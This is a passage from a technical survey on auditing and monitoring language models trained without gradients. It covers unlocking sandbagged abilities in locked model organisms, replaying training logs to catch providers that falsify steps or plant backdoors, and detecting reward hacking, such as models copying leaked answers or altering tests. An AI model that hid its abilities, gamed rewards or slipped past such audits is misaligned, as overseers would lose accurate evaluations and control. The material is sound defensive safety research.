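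The demonstration also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and an honest reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. Choosing the best stage of training raises scores further, whether or not a model is hiding anything. Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain does not measure how much ability it was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, far less than the demonstration did.

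Training on a different task was less reliable. A science demonstration improved Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training on other tasks did not improve Oak's, even though Greenblatt and Roger had found that unlocking one ability could unlock others. An auditor who does not know which ability a model is hiding may therefore train on the wrong task. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluated tasks to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove it exists.

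These results are encouraging for elicitation, but they come from models that other people locked by training. A model that decides for itself when to underperform may be harder to unlock. It might perform well only when it recognises training, or answer so badly that there is nothing for reinforcement learning to reward. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning under a supervisor that could not fully check the answers. This reliably restored performance in maths, science and coding. However, The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and that the method works only while the model cannot tell training from deployment.

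### Noise as a cheaper test

In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed a test for sandbagging that needs no demonstrations or training. The auditor adds random noise of different strengths to the model's weights and checks whether its score rises. The noise may disrupt whatever suppresses an ability before it damages the ability itself. In their experiments, some sandbagging models improved under noise, while benign ones tended to get worse.

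After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this test that adds noise in the form of LoRA adapters. They divided each model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. Picking the best noise level tends to push this ratio above 1 by chance. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 on other tasks. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied too much to classify a model. In earlier tests on models that had been told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

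Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found even less support for the test. They locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and noise failed to unlock any of them. Fine-tuning worked on all eleven. So did a method that edits activations during the forward pass:

h → h − (hᵀv)v + tv

Here h is a layer's activation and v is a unit vector that separates honest from sandbagging behaviour. The edit replaces the activation's component along v with t, the value found in honest examples. It recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden accuracy when applied at a few well-chosen layers.

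The same experiments may explain why noise fails. In a model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed low as they moved the component from its locked value towards its honest one, then rose steeply about 60% of the way along. Random noise spreads over all directions, so it may seldom push a model that far along the one that matters. The edit avoids this problem but needs access to activations and a few examples of honest behaviour to copy. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) adds that anyone who can make such edits has access to the weights, and that ordinary fine-tuning already works in that setting.

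Noise can also cause false alarms. Gan and Isola found that it often improves large models that are hiding nothing. The perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers, not better reasoning.

Retesting the best perturbations on new questions removes some of these false alarms. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 perturbations on each of 18 models, then retested each model's best 20 on new grade-school maths problems. At least one still helped in 12 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected perturbations did. The gains may not be specific to changing the weights, either. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model frozen and added a random bias to its logits, the raw scores it converts into token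 probabilities. On most reasoning tasks, selecting and combining the best of these variants worked at least as well as perturbing all the weights. So improvement under noise may show only that the auditor sampled many different answers and kept the good ones.

### Gradient-free fine-tuning as an untested option

None of these studies used gradient-free fine-tuning to look for withheld abilities, and no other published work appears to have done so. The noise tests come closest, since they also perturb the weights and score the result. But each test makes a single random change, whereas MeZO adds up thousands of small steps.

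There is reason to expect gradient-free training to unlock a locked model. It does best at drawing out what a model can nearly do already, and a locked model has the ability in full. With backpropagation, one demonstration can be enough to unlock it. But the threshold Le and colleagues found could be a serious obstacle. If accuracy does not move until the model is most of the way to unlocking, small perturbations will all get the same score, and a trainer who uses accuracy as the reward will learn nothing. The loss on a demonstration may still fall gradually, so a team should ask for losses if it can get them.

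The missing experiment is fairly simple because Taylor and colleagues have published their models. A researcher could train Cedar and Oak on one demonstration with each of MeZO, the forward gradient and backpropagation, do the same with the benign models, and compare the gains and the number of forward passes. If MeZO failed where backpropagation succeeded, finding nothing in an audit where the provider runs the perturbations would be weak evidence that the model had no hidden capabilities.

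## The training log and how an auditor can replay it

A provider that trains a model without gradients can keep a step log, which records the random seed, the scalar result and the settings of every step. With this log and the starting model, an auditor can rebuild the trained weights and compare them with the delivered weights. The auditor can also check individual entries against the training data.

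### Why the log is so small

A MeZO step subtracts ηpz from the weights, where η is the learning rate, p is the projected gradient and z is a random direction. Only z is as large as the model, and an auditor can regenerate it from the seed. *SeedFlood* (2026), a method for training one model on many computers, has each computer rebuild the others' updates from a seed and a number in the same way. A full gradient can't be rebuilt like this, because every entry depends on the training examples. An auditor without a stored copy of the gradient must run those examples forwards and backwards through the model again.

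Malladi and colleagues calculate that the log of a 20,000-step MeZO run on a 66-billion-weight model takes less than 0.1 megabytes. The log contains one master seed, which generates the seeds for all the steps, and a two-byte projected gradient for each step. A set of LoRA adapters would take 38 megabytes, and the full weights take about 132 gigabytes at two bytes each. Rebuilding the weights from the log requires no training data or forward passes, because the update depends on the data only through the projected gradient, which is already in the log.

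Some systems already rebuild models this way. In *Efficient Zeroth-Order Federated Finetuning of Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025), devices fine-tune a model on private data and upload only seeds and projected gradients. A server uses these to reconstruct each device's exact model. *FeedSign* (2025) keeps only the sign of each projected gradient, which takes one bit per step. A log of 10,000 steps then takes 1,250 bytes if the seeds can be computed from the step numbers.

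The training log for an evolution strategy must contain one seed and one score for each perturbed copy. A 500-step run with 30 copies per step, as in the Countdown experiments, would produce 15,000 pairs, or about 120 kilobytes at four bytes per number.

Other gradient-free methods need a larger record. Dust's weight updates depend on each layer's inputs, so an auditor would need the training data and the forward passes to repeat the updates. ZO-Act chooses its search directions from activations, so its log would have to include those directions. For the method that learns how strongly to perturb each block of weights, the auditor would also need the small networks that set the strength.

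### Rebuilding the exact weights

*ZOCHECK* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses step logs to recover training runs after a crash. After each step, the system writes an entry with the step number, seed, projected gradient, step size η and perturbation size ε. An entry takes a few tens of bytes, and logging added only 0.48 seconds to an entire run. A separate process on the machine's CPU applies each entry to its own copy of the model, and that copy survives if the training program crashes.

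To end up with exactly the same weights, a replay must repeat the operations that perturb and restore them (+εz, −2εz, +εz) as well as the update that follows. These operations cancel in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each one. Suppose a machine stores weights to three decimal places and MeZO perturbs a weight of 0.500 by 0.0007. The first addition gives 0.5007, which the machine rounds to 0.501. Subtracting 0.0014 gives 0.4996, which rounds to 0.500, and the last addition gives 0.501 again. The original run therefore applies its update to 0.501, while a replay that skipped the three operations would apply it to 0.500.

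Sun, Huang and colleagues replayed a half-precision run both ways. The average and the largest difference between the two sets of weights grew at every length they sampled, from 200 to 800 steps. When ZOCheck repeated every operation in order, the recovered weights matched those of an uninterrupted run bit for bit, after one crash and after three. The researchers confirmed this by comparing a hash of all the weights after every step. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any part of the file changes.)

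An auditor also needs exact replay. If replay reproduces the weights only approximately, the auditor has to accept near matches. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a small change to the weights could be enough to insert a backdoor. With exact replay, the auditor can compare two hashes instead.

The log must specify the software as well as the numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Even on one Nvidia GPU, the random numbers depend on how the chip divides the work. They solve this with a counter-based generator, which computes the random number for position i directly from the seed and i, so the division of work doesn't change the result.

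Some chips also round once when computing a × b + c, while others round twice, which can change the last digit of the result. Adding ε times z to a weight has this form. Sun, Huang and colleagues leave exact replay across different processor types to future work.

Replaying MeZO avoids one of the main causes of mismatches between machines. The result of a long sum depends on the order in which the machine adds and rounds the terms, and different chips use different orders. Gradient training involves such sums throughout the forward and backward passes, but MeZO replay avoids them because it updates each weight separately. An evolution strategy's update adds up the contributions of all the copies, so its log must specify the order in which to add them.

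Replay takes less computation than training, but replaying a long run can still take hours. Sun, Huang and colleagues replayed one step of Llama-3.1-8B in 2.48 seconds on a 128-thread server processor, while the original step took 7.87 seconds on a GPU. At that speed, replaying 20,000 steps would take about 14 hours. The same number of steps for Qwen3-8B would take about 37 hours. Replay time grows with the number of steps, but not with text length or batch size. If the provider also saves the weights periodically, several auditors can replay different parts of the run in parallel.

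An exact match is strong evidence that the weights came from the logged steps. A 20,000-step MeZO run can move the weights only within the space spanned by its random directions, one per step. In a model with 8 billion weights, that space contains on average 1/400,000 of the squared length of an arbitrary change to the weights. A provider that trained the model by backpropagation almost certainly could not invent a 20,000-step log that leads to the same weights. However, the auditor also needs a trusted copy of the starting model, because a provider could have put a backdoor in it before the first step.

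### Checking the log against the data

Suppose a provider says that it trained on a set of medical questions but actually used other data. If it records the seeds and projected gradients from the actual training run, replaying the log will reproduce the delivered weights exactly. Replay alone cannot reveal the deception, because it never uses the data.

To check whether a projected gradient came from the declared data, the auditor must rebuild the weights as they were just before that step and run the two forward passes on the batch the provider declared for that step. The auditor then compares the resulting projected gradient with the one in the log.

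The auditor can check a random sample of steps this way. If 1% of 20,000 steps are false, checking one random step has a 99% chance of missing them, but the chance that 300 checks all miss is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The 300 checks take 600 forward passes, compared with 40,000 for the whole run.

This comparison leaves out the time to rebuild the weights. At the speeds measured for Llama-3.1-8B, 300 checks would take about 40 minutes on the GPU, but replaying the log to reach the sampled steps would take about 14 hours, compared with about 44 hours for the original training. The auditor has to replay the log anyway to verify the final weights, and can pause at the sampled steps to run the checks.

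Random checks are much less likely to catch a few false steps. If only ten of the 20,000 are false, 300 checks miss all of them about 86% of the time, and the auditor would need to check about 5,200 steps to reduce that chance to 5%. In gradient-based training this would be a serious weakness, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to insert a backdoor. Ten false MeZO steps of ordinary size would probably do much less, since each moves the weights along one random direction. A provider could make the steps larger, but then their projected gradients would stand out in the log. An auditor can read all 20,000 values with little effort, and should check the most unusual ones as well as a random sample.

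Numerical differences between machines complicate the comparison. With ε = 0.001, the auditor divides the difference between the two losses by 0.002, which multiplies any discrepancy in that difference by 500. A discrepancy of 0.0001 changes the projected gradient by 0.05. If two machines using half precision round a loss of just over 2 to adjacent values, the projected gradient changes by about 1, which is more than the projected gradient of 0.8 in the earlier example of an outside team steering a provider's training.

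A wide tolerance could let a dishonest provider shift every projected gradient slightly towards a hidden goal, but if the tolerance is too narrow, honest providers will fail the audit. It is safest for the auditor to use the same type of chip and software as the provider, with settings that make the forward passes repeatable. Recording both losses would also help, because the auditor could compare each one before the division magnifies the error. A log of signs alone, like FeedSign's, is less sensitive to hardware differences, since two machines would produce different signs only when the losses were almost equal.

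### Fixing the seeds and the data order before the run

A provider could also cheat without falsifying the log. At each step, it could try a hundred seeds and keep one whose correctly computed update also serves a hidden objective. The log would still reproduce the weights, and every projected gradient would match the declared data. The provider could choose batches in the same way. To prevent both, the provider and the auditor should fix all the seeds and the order of the data before training starts.

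Choi and colleagues propose a way to do this for gradient-based training. The provider hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed for the run. The seed determines the initial weights and the data order. If the provider changes even one bit of one example, it gets a completely different order. In a MeZO run, the same seed could also generate the perturbations.

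Deriving the seed from the data also prevents the provider from designing a dataset around known seeds, because it must choose the dataset before it can know the seed. The provider can still try different values for its own number, but the auditor could supply that number instead once the provider has committed to the dataset.

The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during training. Evolution strategies may avoid much of this difficulty. If the problems come from a fixed set and the copies answer without random sampling, as in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, an auditor could regenerate and score each answer. But a tiny numerical difference can change one token, and then the rest of the answer may differ too.

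### Audits of gradient-based training

Auditing gradient-based training requires much larger records. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the provider saves the weights every k steps and records which examples it used. The verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the result if it is within a distance δ of the next saved set. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates.

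*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest provider can exploit both the verifier's tolerance for differences and its choice of which updates to check. If the provider knows that the verifier will check the largest updates, it can control which updates are largest. Fake sets of weights can also pass if they are close enough together. In one earlier attack, the settings allowed the weights to differ by 10% after 100 steps. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how optimisation works in deep learning. An auditor of a MeZO log should likewise not check only the largest projected gradients.

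Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less computation. Models temporarily fit the examples they have just seen better than other examples, so a verifier can look for this effect in each saved set of weights. Using 1% of the examples, this test and the check on data order together take about 1.3% as much computation as training. The test cannot reveal extra data that the provider kept secret, because the verifier has no such examples to test. Retraining the affected part of the run can expose the extra data, but a small addition in a few places may escape detection. The temporary effect may also be too weak to use in a MeZO run, where each batch influences the weights through a single number.

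#### Sealed records and exact replay

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, designed an audit for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model with LoRA. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the provider records hashes of the batch and of the training state before and after the step. It also records the loss, the learning rate and the size of the update. Each record includes a hash of the previous one.
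2. Every five steps, the provider saves the complete training state: the adapters, Adam's running averages, the state of the random generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the records so that it can no longer change them.
4. Only then does a random draw select the steps to audit.
5. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last saved state before it, repeats the training up to that step and requires an exact match.

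In a 100-step test on a 7-billion-weight model, the researchers planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The random draw selected ten steps. The auditor accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the provider had reported an update of size 0 and replay gave about 0.085. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, while the original training took 363 seconds. Separate, targeted checks detected the other two false steps.

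Xia and colleagues also tried focusing the audit on suspicious steps. About 80% of the checks went to the 15% of steps with the most unusual loss changes or update sizes. When the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate at some steps, this cut the audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another, compared with random checks. When the provider had skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with random checks, because the skipped steps did not look unusual. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have. A provider can also report ordinary-looking values to avoid attention.

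Replay was exact for all 2,100 steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but the auditor needed matching hardware and software. Together, record-keeping and the settings that made training repeatable slowed the 7-billion-weight model's training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor also sees the client's data and the training states.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the need for matching hardware. They pretrained a model with 1.6 billion weights using operations that give identical results on several kinds of chip. They published the data, a hash for every step and the weights every 100 steps, so volunteers can each replay a few steps and together cover the whole run. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software.

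#### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows for slight differences in results between chips. The provider saves the trained weights, and any state the optimiser needs, at the end of each long interval and commits to them before a random draw selects intervals to audit. A committee of auditors repeats each selected interval from its starting point. Each auditor then computes two gradients on the same batch, one with the weights from the replay and one with the weights the provider saved.

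The auditor compares the two gradients entry by entry and sorts the differences by size. Before training, the researchers measured how large these differences get in honest runs on ten types of GPU, and set limits at a series of percentiles. If the difference at any percentile exceeds its limit, the auditor rejects the interval. Checking the whole range can reveal a large change to a few entries that an average might hide.

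Su and colleagues tested providers that left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used lower precision or altered the data. The auditors caught every case in the intervals they checked. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as the limits allowed. On Qwen3-4B, this attack succeeded for 86% of the targets without the limits and for none within them. When the auditors instead compared weights by a single distance, as in proof-of-learning, and repeated intervals of 2,000 steps, the same attack succeeded every time.

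The auditors wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps when they used limits calibrated for the same configuration. The highest rate was 1.1%, when the researchers reused limits from a different dataset.

For a million steps of training on 25 million weights, saving every 2,000th step instead of every step cuts storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. A million two-byte projected gradients take only 2 megabytes, whatever the size of the model. With a committee of five auditing 5% of the intervals between saved steps, the extra computation was 14.3%.

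At that rate, the committee checks 25 of the 500 intervals, so a provider that cheats in only one has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The system therefore requires a deposit that the provider loses if caught, which may not deter someone who values a backdoor more than the money. The system also assumes that most of the committee is honest. It does not cover attacks on the optimiser's state or keep the data private during an audit.

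| Method | What the provider stores | What the auditor repeats | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeZO step log | Seeds, projected gradients and settings | All weight updates, plus two forward passes for each sampled step | The weights exactly, and the projected gradients exactly or within a tolerance |
| Proof-of-learning | Weights every k steps and a list of examples | The largest updates | Weights, within a set distance |
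| ReplayAudit | Sealed records and the full state every five steps | Sampled steps and those leading up to them | Weights, optimiser state and reported values, exactly |
| OPEN-1B | Data, a hash for every step and weights every 100 steps | Any step, shared among many auditors | Weights, exactly |
| OVIG | Weights and optimiser state at the ends of intervals | Sampled intervals | Gradients, within calibrated limits |

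A gradient-free audit could use ReplayAudit's sealing and random draw without saving the full state every five steps, because the auditor can rebuild that state from the log. ZOCheck instead assumes the log is accurate, which is reasonable for recovering from a crash but not for auditing a provider that might cheat.

#### Proofs without disclosure

All these audits require the auditor to see the data, the weights or both. A zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, could avoid this. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can certify that every forward pass, backward pass and update used the data and weights the provider had committed to. A narrower kind certifies only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the computation it requires does not depend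 on the number of training steps.

Proving every step is slow. Xia and colleagues cite a system for LoRA fine-tuning that takes 122 to 249 seconds per step. MeZO has no backward pass to prove, but it needs far more steps, which would probably outweigh the time saved on each one.

### Harmful data and objectives

A provider can follow its declared procedure exactly and still produce a harmful model. If the declared dataset contains poisoned examples, replaying the log will still reproduce the weights, and every projected gradient will match. Xia and colleagues state that their audit cannot detect this. Donaghy and colleagues note that an exact audit does not remove a model's biases, although it shows the auditor exactly which data the model learned from.

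Replaying the training log does not reveal a flawed objective. Suppose a provider rewards a model for passing a set of software tests, and the model learns to pass them without fixing the software. An auditor who reruns the same flawed tests will get the same high rewards. To find the fault, the auditor has to examine the data, the scoring code and the trained model's behaviour. The log also covers only the training that the provider declared, and finding undeclared runs requires verifying whole data centres.

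## What can be inspected during training without gradients

A safety team may want to monitor a model during training so they can stop the run if the model starts exploiting a flaw in its reward. A gradient-free run still produces most of what the team would inspect, because losses, outputs and activations all come from forward passes. It doesn't produce gradients, which many methods use to trace a behaviour to particular training examples or to keep updates in a trusted direction.

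### Losses, outputs and written reasoning

Loss and reward curves are still available without gradients, but they describe perturbed models. MeZO measures the loss at θ + εz and θ − εz, not at θ. When ε is small, the average of the two is very close to L(θ), so the difference hardly matters. In an evolution strategy the perturbations are usually larger, and the population's average reward can differ noticeably from the reward of the model at its centre, which is the one the provider will release. The team should therefore score the unperturbed model as well. With a population of 30, doing so every ten steps adds about 0.3% more evaluations.

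The training objective determines whether a run produces any outputs to read. When MeZO trains on the loss of fixed texts, the model scores those texts without generating any, so the team has to sample answers separately, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. An evolution strategy that rewards answers generates them during training. The Countdown runs, with 30 copies of the model and 200 problems, would produce 6,000 answers per step and three million in 500 steps. A provider may not want to store them all, but it can regenerate any of them from the seeds if the copies answer without random sampling.

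Written reasoning is also as readable in a gradient-free run as in any other, but it may be becoming less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

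### Gradients, optimiser state and weight changes

Backpropagation normally sums the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so even gradient-based runs rarely keep a separate gradient for each example. A MeZO run computes no gradients, but if the trainer saves each example's two losses, their difference divided by 2ε gives the slope of that example's loss along z, which is a small part of its gradient.

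An auditor can estimate the size of the gradient from the step log alone. For normally distributed z, the squared projected gradient averages ‖∇L‖², the squared length of the gradient. An estimate from a single step has a typical error of about 140%, but averaging over 200 steps reduces the error to about 10%. The auditor can plot these averages and look for sudden jumps.

One MeZO update shows almost nothing about the gradient's direction, because in a model with 8 billion weights the cosine similarity between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/90,000. Plain MeZO and the evolution strategies described earlier also lack Adam's running averages. Adam-style versions of MeZO store these averages, but the averages contain little information about individual weights.

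An auditor can still inspect how the weights change between checkpoints, and with a step log can rebuild the weights at any step, including weights the provider never saved. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, which helps an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. The changes may be harder to interpret after training with MeZO, because it moves every trained weight a little in random directions, and this noise could obscure the few neurons that matter.

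If the model is differentiable, an auditor can compute its gradient afterwards at a checkpoint, as OVIG's auditors do, with little computation. One gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so computing one every 200 steps of a 20,000-step MeZO run adds the equivalent of 300 forward passes to the run's 40,000. Memory is the bigger problem. The provider may have avoided backpropagation because it lacked memory, but the auditor can use a larger machine.

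Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, show what such a check can find. Their method, GRIFT, looks for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. In one experiment, maths problems came with the right answer disguised as a problem number, and the model learned to copy it while writing plausible working. GRIFT proceeds as follows:

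1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and attach small LoRA adapters to them.
2. For each response, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the adapters.
3. Compress the gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Sort all the responses into two clusters.
5. Inspect 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking.

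Wang and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacking caught. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, GRIFT scored about 80%, while a 72-billion-weight model that read the written reasoning scored about 40%. On programming tasks, GRIFT again scored about 80%, and a smaller model that read the reasoning scored about 10%. GRIFT did worse once hacking made up over 90% of the maths responses, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

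GRIFT needs only a checkpoint and some responses, so it could also examine a model trained without gradients, although Wang and colleagues tested it on models trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning. It could even work without a backward pass, because each number in the compressed gradient is a slope along one fixed random direction, which two forward passes can estimate. A fingerprint of 1,000 numbers would take 2,000 forward passes per response, so backpropagation takes much less computation wherever it is possible.

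### Tracing behaviour to training examples

If a model starts giving dangerous advice, the team will want to know which training examples caused it. An influence estimate predicts how the loss on a test question t would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example x. The classical formula is

influence = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(t)

where ℓ is the loss on one example and H is the Hessian of the training loss. A negative value means that more weight on x would lower the loss on t. Large models make H⁻¹ impractical to compute exactly, so most methods approximate it or leave it out. TracIn, a simpler method from 2020, multiplies the two gradients at several checkpoints and adds up the results. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that such approximations work much less well for deep networks than the exact formula does for simple convex models, so even a gradient-based run does not give the team a reliable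 list of causes.

*ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates every part of the formula from forward passes. It first estimates the average gradient over a set of test questions, then uses gradient-free optimisation to find a weight change, Δ, that approximates H⁻¹ times that gradient. Finally, it scores each training example by measuring its loss at the original weights and again after a small move along Δ, which takes two forward passes per example.

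On Llama-2-7B with LoRA adapters, this took at most 13.3 gigabytes of memory and about 44 hours, compared with 34.4 gigabytes and 43 hours for the gradient-based equivalent. He and colleagues then used the scores to select 10,000 fine-tuning examples from 200,000. With Qwen3-0.6B, four versions of the method averaged 50.9 to 52.0 on three benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for a random selection and 47.9 to 51.0 for the gradient-based equivalents. This is good evidence that the method finds useful data in bulk, but the benchmarks don't measure the harder task of finding the few examples behind one particular behaviour.

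*Z0-Inf* (Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar, 2025) needs only saved checkpoints and the loss of each example at each checkpoint. If an example's loss falls by 0.2 between two checkpoints, the method assumes that the example's gradient lies along the line between them and is just long enough to explain the fall. Two examples whose losses rise and fall together therefore get a high influence score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B 100 times on random 70% samples of the data and measuring how much including each example changed the model's losses. Z0-Inf matched these measurements better than TracIn did for an example's effect on its own loss, which helps to find mislabelled data. All the methods matched them much less well for effects on other questions.

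Either method could run on checkpoints from a gradient-free run, but He and colleagues built theirs for selecting data, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested theirs on models trained with gradients. MeZO also allows a more direct calculation, which neither paper tries. If a step uses a batch of B examples, example x contributes −(η/B)pₓz to the update, where pₓ is its slope along z. This changes the loss on a test question by about

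−(η/B) pₓ pₜ

where pₜ is the test question's slope along the same z. Suppose pₓ is 3, pₜ is 2, the batch has 16 examples and the step size is 10⁻⁶. Example x then lowered the test loss by about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at that step. Adding up these amounts over all the steps that used x gives its total direct effect.

The trainer can measure pₜ by running the test question alongside each batch without counting it in the update. For a 20,000-step run, saving a two-byte slope for each training example in every batch would add only 640 kilobytes to the log. The sum depends on the random directions drawn in that run, so another run with different seeds could give a different ranking. It also leaves out each update's indirect effect on later steps.

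In an evolution strategy, the population's scores contain similar information. If the perturbations are small enough for each loss to change almost linearly, the correlation between two examples' losses across the perturbed copies of the model estimates the cosine similarity of their gradients. The scores can therefore show which examples push the weights in similar directions. With thirty copies, the error is about 0.18, which is too large for most pairs of examples. Pooling 500 steps would reduce it to about 0.008, but the weights change during those steps.

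Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *DAUNCE* that correlations of this kind identify influential data. They fine-tuned many slightly different copies of a model and compared each training example's loss with each test question's loss across the copies. To check the rankings, they removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. On a maths benchmark, accuracy fell more when they removed the examples ranked highest by DAUNCE than when they removed those ranked highest by LoGra, a gradient-based method. However, the copies in DAUNCE came from separate training runs with altered objectives, and the random perturbations in an evolution strategy may be less informative.

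### Watching the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, link reward hacking to a change in the direction of training. They subtracted the starting weights from the current ones and found, for each weight matrix, the output direction that accounted for most of the change (its leading singular direction). They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

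The model was Qwen2.5-3B, and the task was again maths problems with leaked answers. In a clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run with reward hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. This preliminary study covers one model and one loophole. The measured reward was near its maximum by about step 50, so a comparison between steps 20 and 80 confirms hacking after the fact but has not been shown to work as an early warning.

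The measurement uses only weights, so a team can repeat it on a gradient-free run, but the result may mean something different. Each MeZO update is mostly random with respect to the gradient, and the accumulated noise can change the leading direction even when nothing is wrong. A team that applied the threshold from a gradient-based run could get constant false alarms, so it would first have to measure how much the direction drifts in clean gradient-free runs with the same settings. Large ES populations produce less noisy updates and should cause fewer false alarms.

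Deng and colleagues also propose a remedy that uses gradients directly. They train the model briefly on clean data, find the leading output directions U of the resulting change, and keep only the part of each later gradient that lies along them:

G → UΛUᵀG

Here G is the gradient for one weight matrix, and Λ gives more weight to the stronger directions. After two passes through the data, the true reward, measured without the loophole, had fallen to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but was still 0.529 with five trusted directions.

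A gradient-free run has no gradient G to project, but the trainer could apply the same projection to MeZO's gradient estimate or perturb the weights only along the trusted directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, five trusted output directions would leave about 20,000 dimensions to search instead of nearly 17 million, so the estimate would be much less noisy. This is untested, and finding good trusted directions without gradients could be difficult.

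### Models that cannot be differentiated

An auditor cannot compute useful gradients later if the model has none, as with the integer-only network that Sarkar and colleagues trained with EGGROLL. Influence formulas and GRIFT then cannot be applied directly. The auditor can substitute a nonzero slope for the rounding, but this gives the gradient of a different, smoother model, and the auditor has to check how well it predicts the real model's behaviour.

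Backpropagation sometimes gives a wrong answer. Sarkar and colleagues cite a 2017 network by Foerster, trained with an evolution strategy, whose only nonlinearity comes from floating-point rounding error. Standard backpropagation ignores rounding, so it would treat the whole network as linear. Liu and colleagues also point to systems that combine neural networks with simulators, symbolic logic or outside tools. An auditor can differentiate the neural parts of such a system, but the gradient stops at the other parts.

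Methods that rely only on measured losses still work without gradients. Z0-Inf requires only checkpoints and losses, and an evolution strategy's scores can show whether the same perturbations affect the model's performance on two examples in similar ways. An auditor can also retrain the model without a suspected group of examples, which is the most direct test but takes the most compute.

### Evidence from the perturbed copies

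Unlike ordinary training, an evolution strategy produces scores for many models close to the current one, as well as their outputs if the provider keeps them. This evidence shows whether a behaviour is stable. If the current model and all 30 of its slightly altered copies refuse a harmful request, the refusal survives small random changes to the weights. If ten of the copies comply, the refusal is fragile, even though a test of the current model alone would find nothing wrong.

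The training problems may never prompt the behaviour the team cares about, so the team can add its own test prompts and leave them out of the reward. Adding 20 prompts to 200 training problems increases the number of answers by 10%. Thirty copies are still a small sample, since no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

The scores can also show where training is heading. Suppose three of the 30 copies pass a programming test by altering the test, and each gets a reward two standard deviations above the average. The update will move the weights towards those of all three, even if the unperturbed model has never altered a test. A team could notice this early by reading the highest-scoring copies' answers. In GRPO, a sampled answer that cheats and gets a high reward provides a similar warning, but it does not show how the behaviour depends on the weights.

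Strong noise can damage a model in general, so the team should check whether the copies that misbehave have also become worse at ordinary tasks. Stability under random noise also does not imply stability under further training, which moves the weights in a chosen direction. In the sandbagging experiments, for example, noise failed to unlock models that fine-tuning unlocked easily. MeZO's two copies are of little use for this purpose because they are so close to the current weights.

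Researchers have used nearby models to look for safety problems, though not by reading an ES population. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) detects anomalies from the losses of models sampled around the trained weights. It relies on Bayesian influence functions, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) defines as

influence = −Cov(ℓ(x; w), φ(w))

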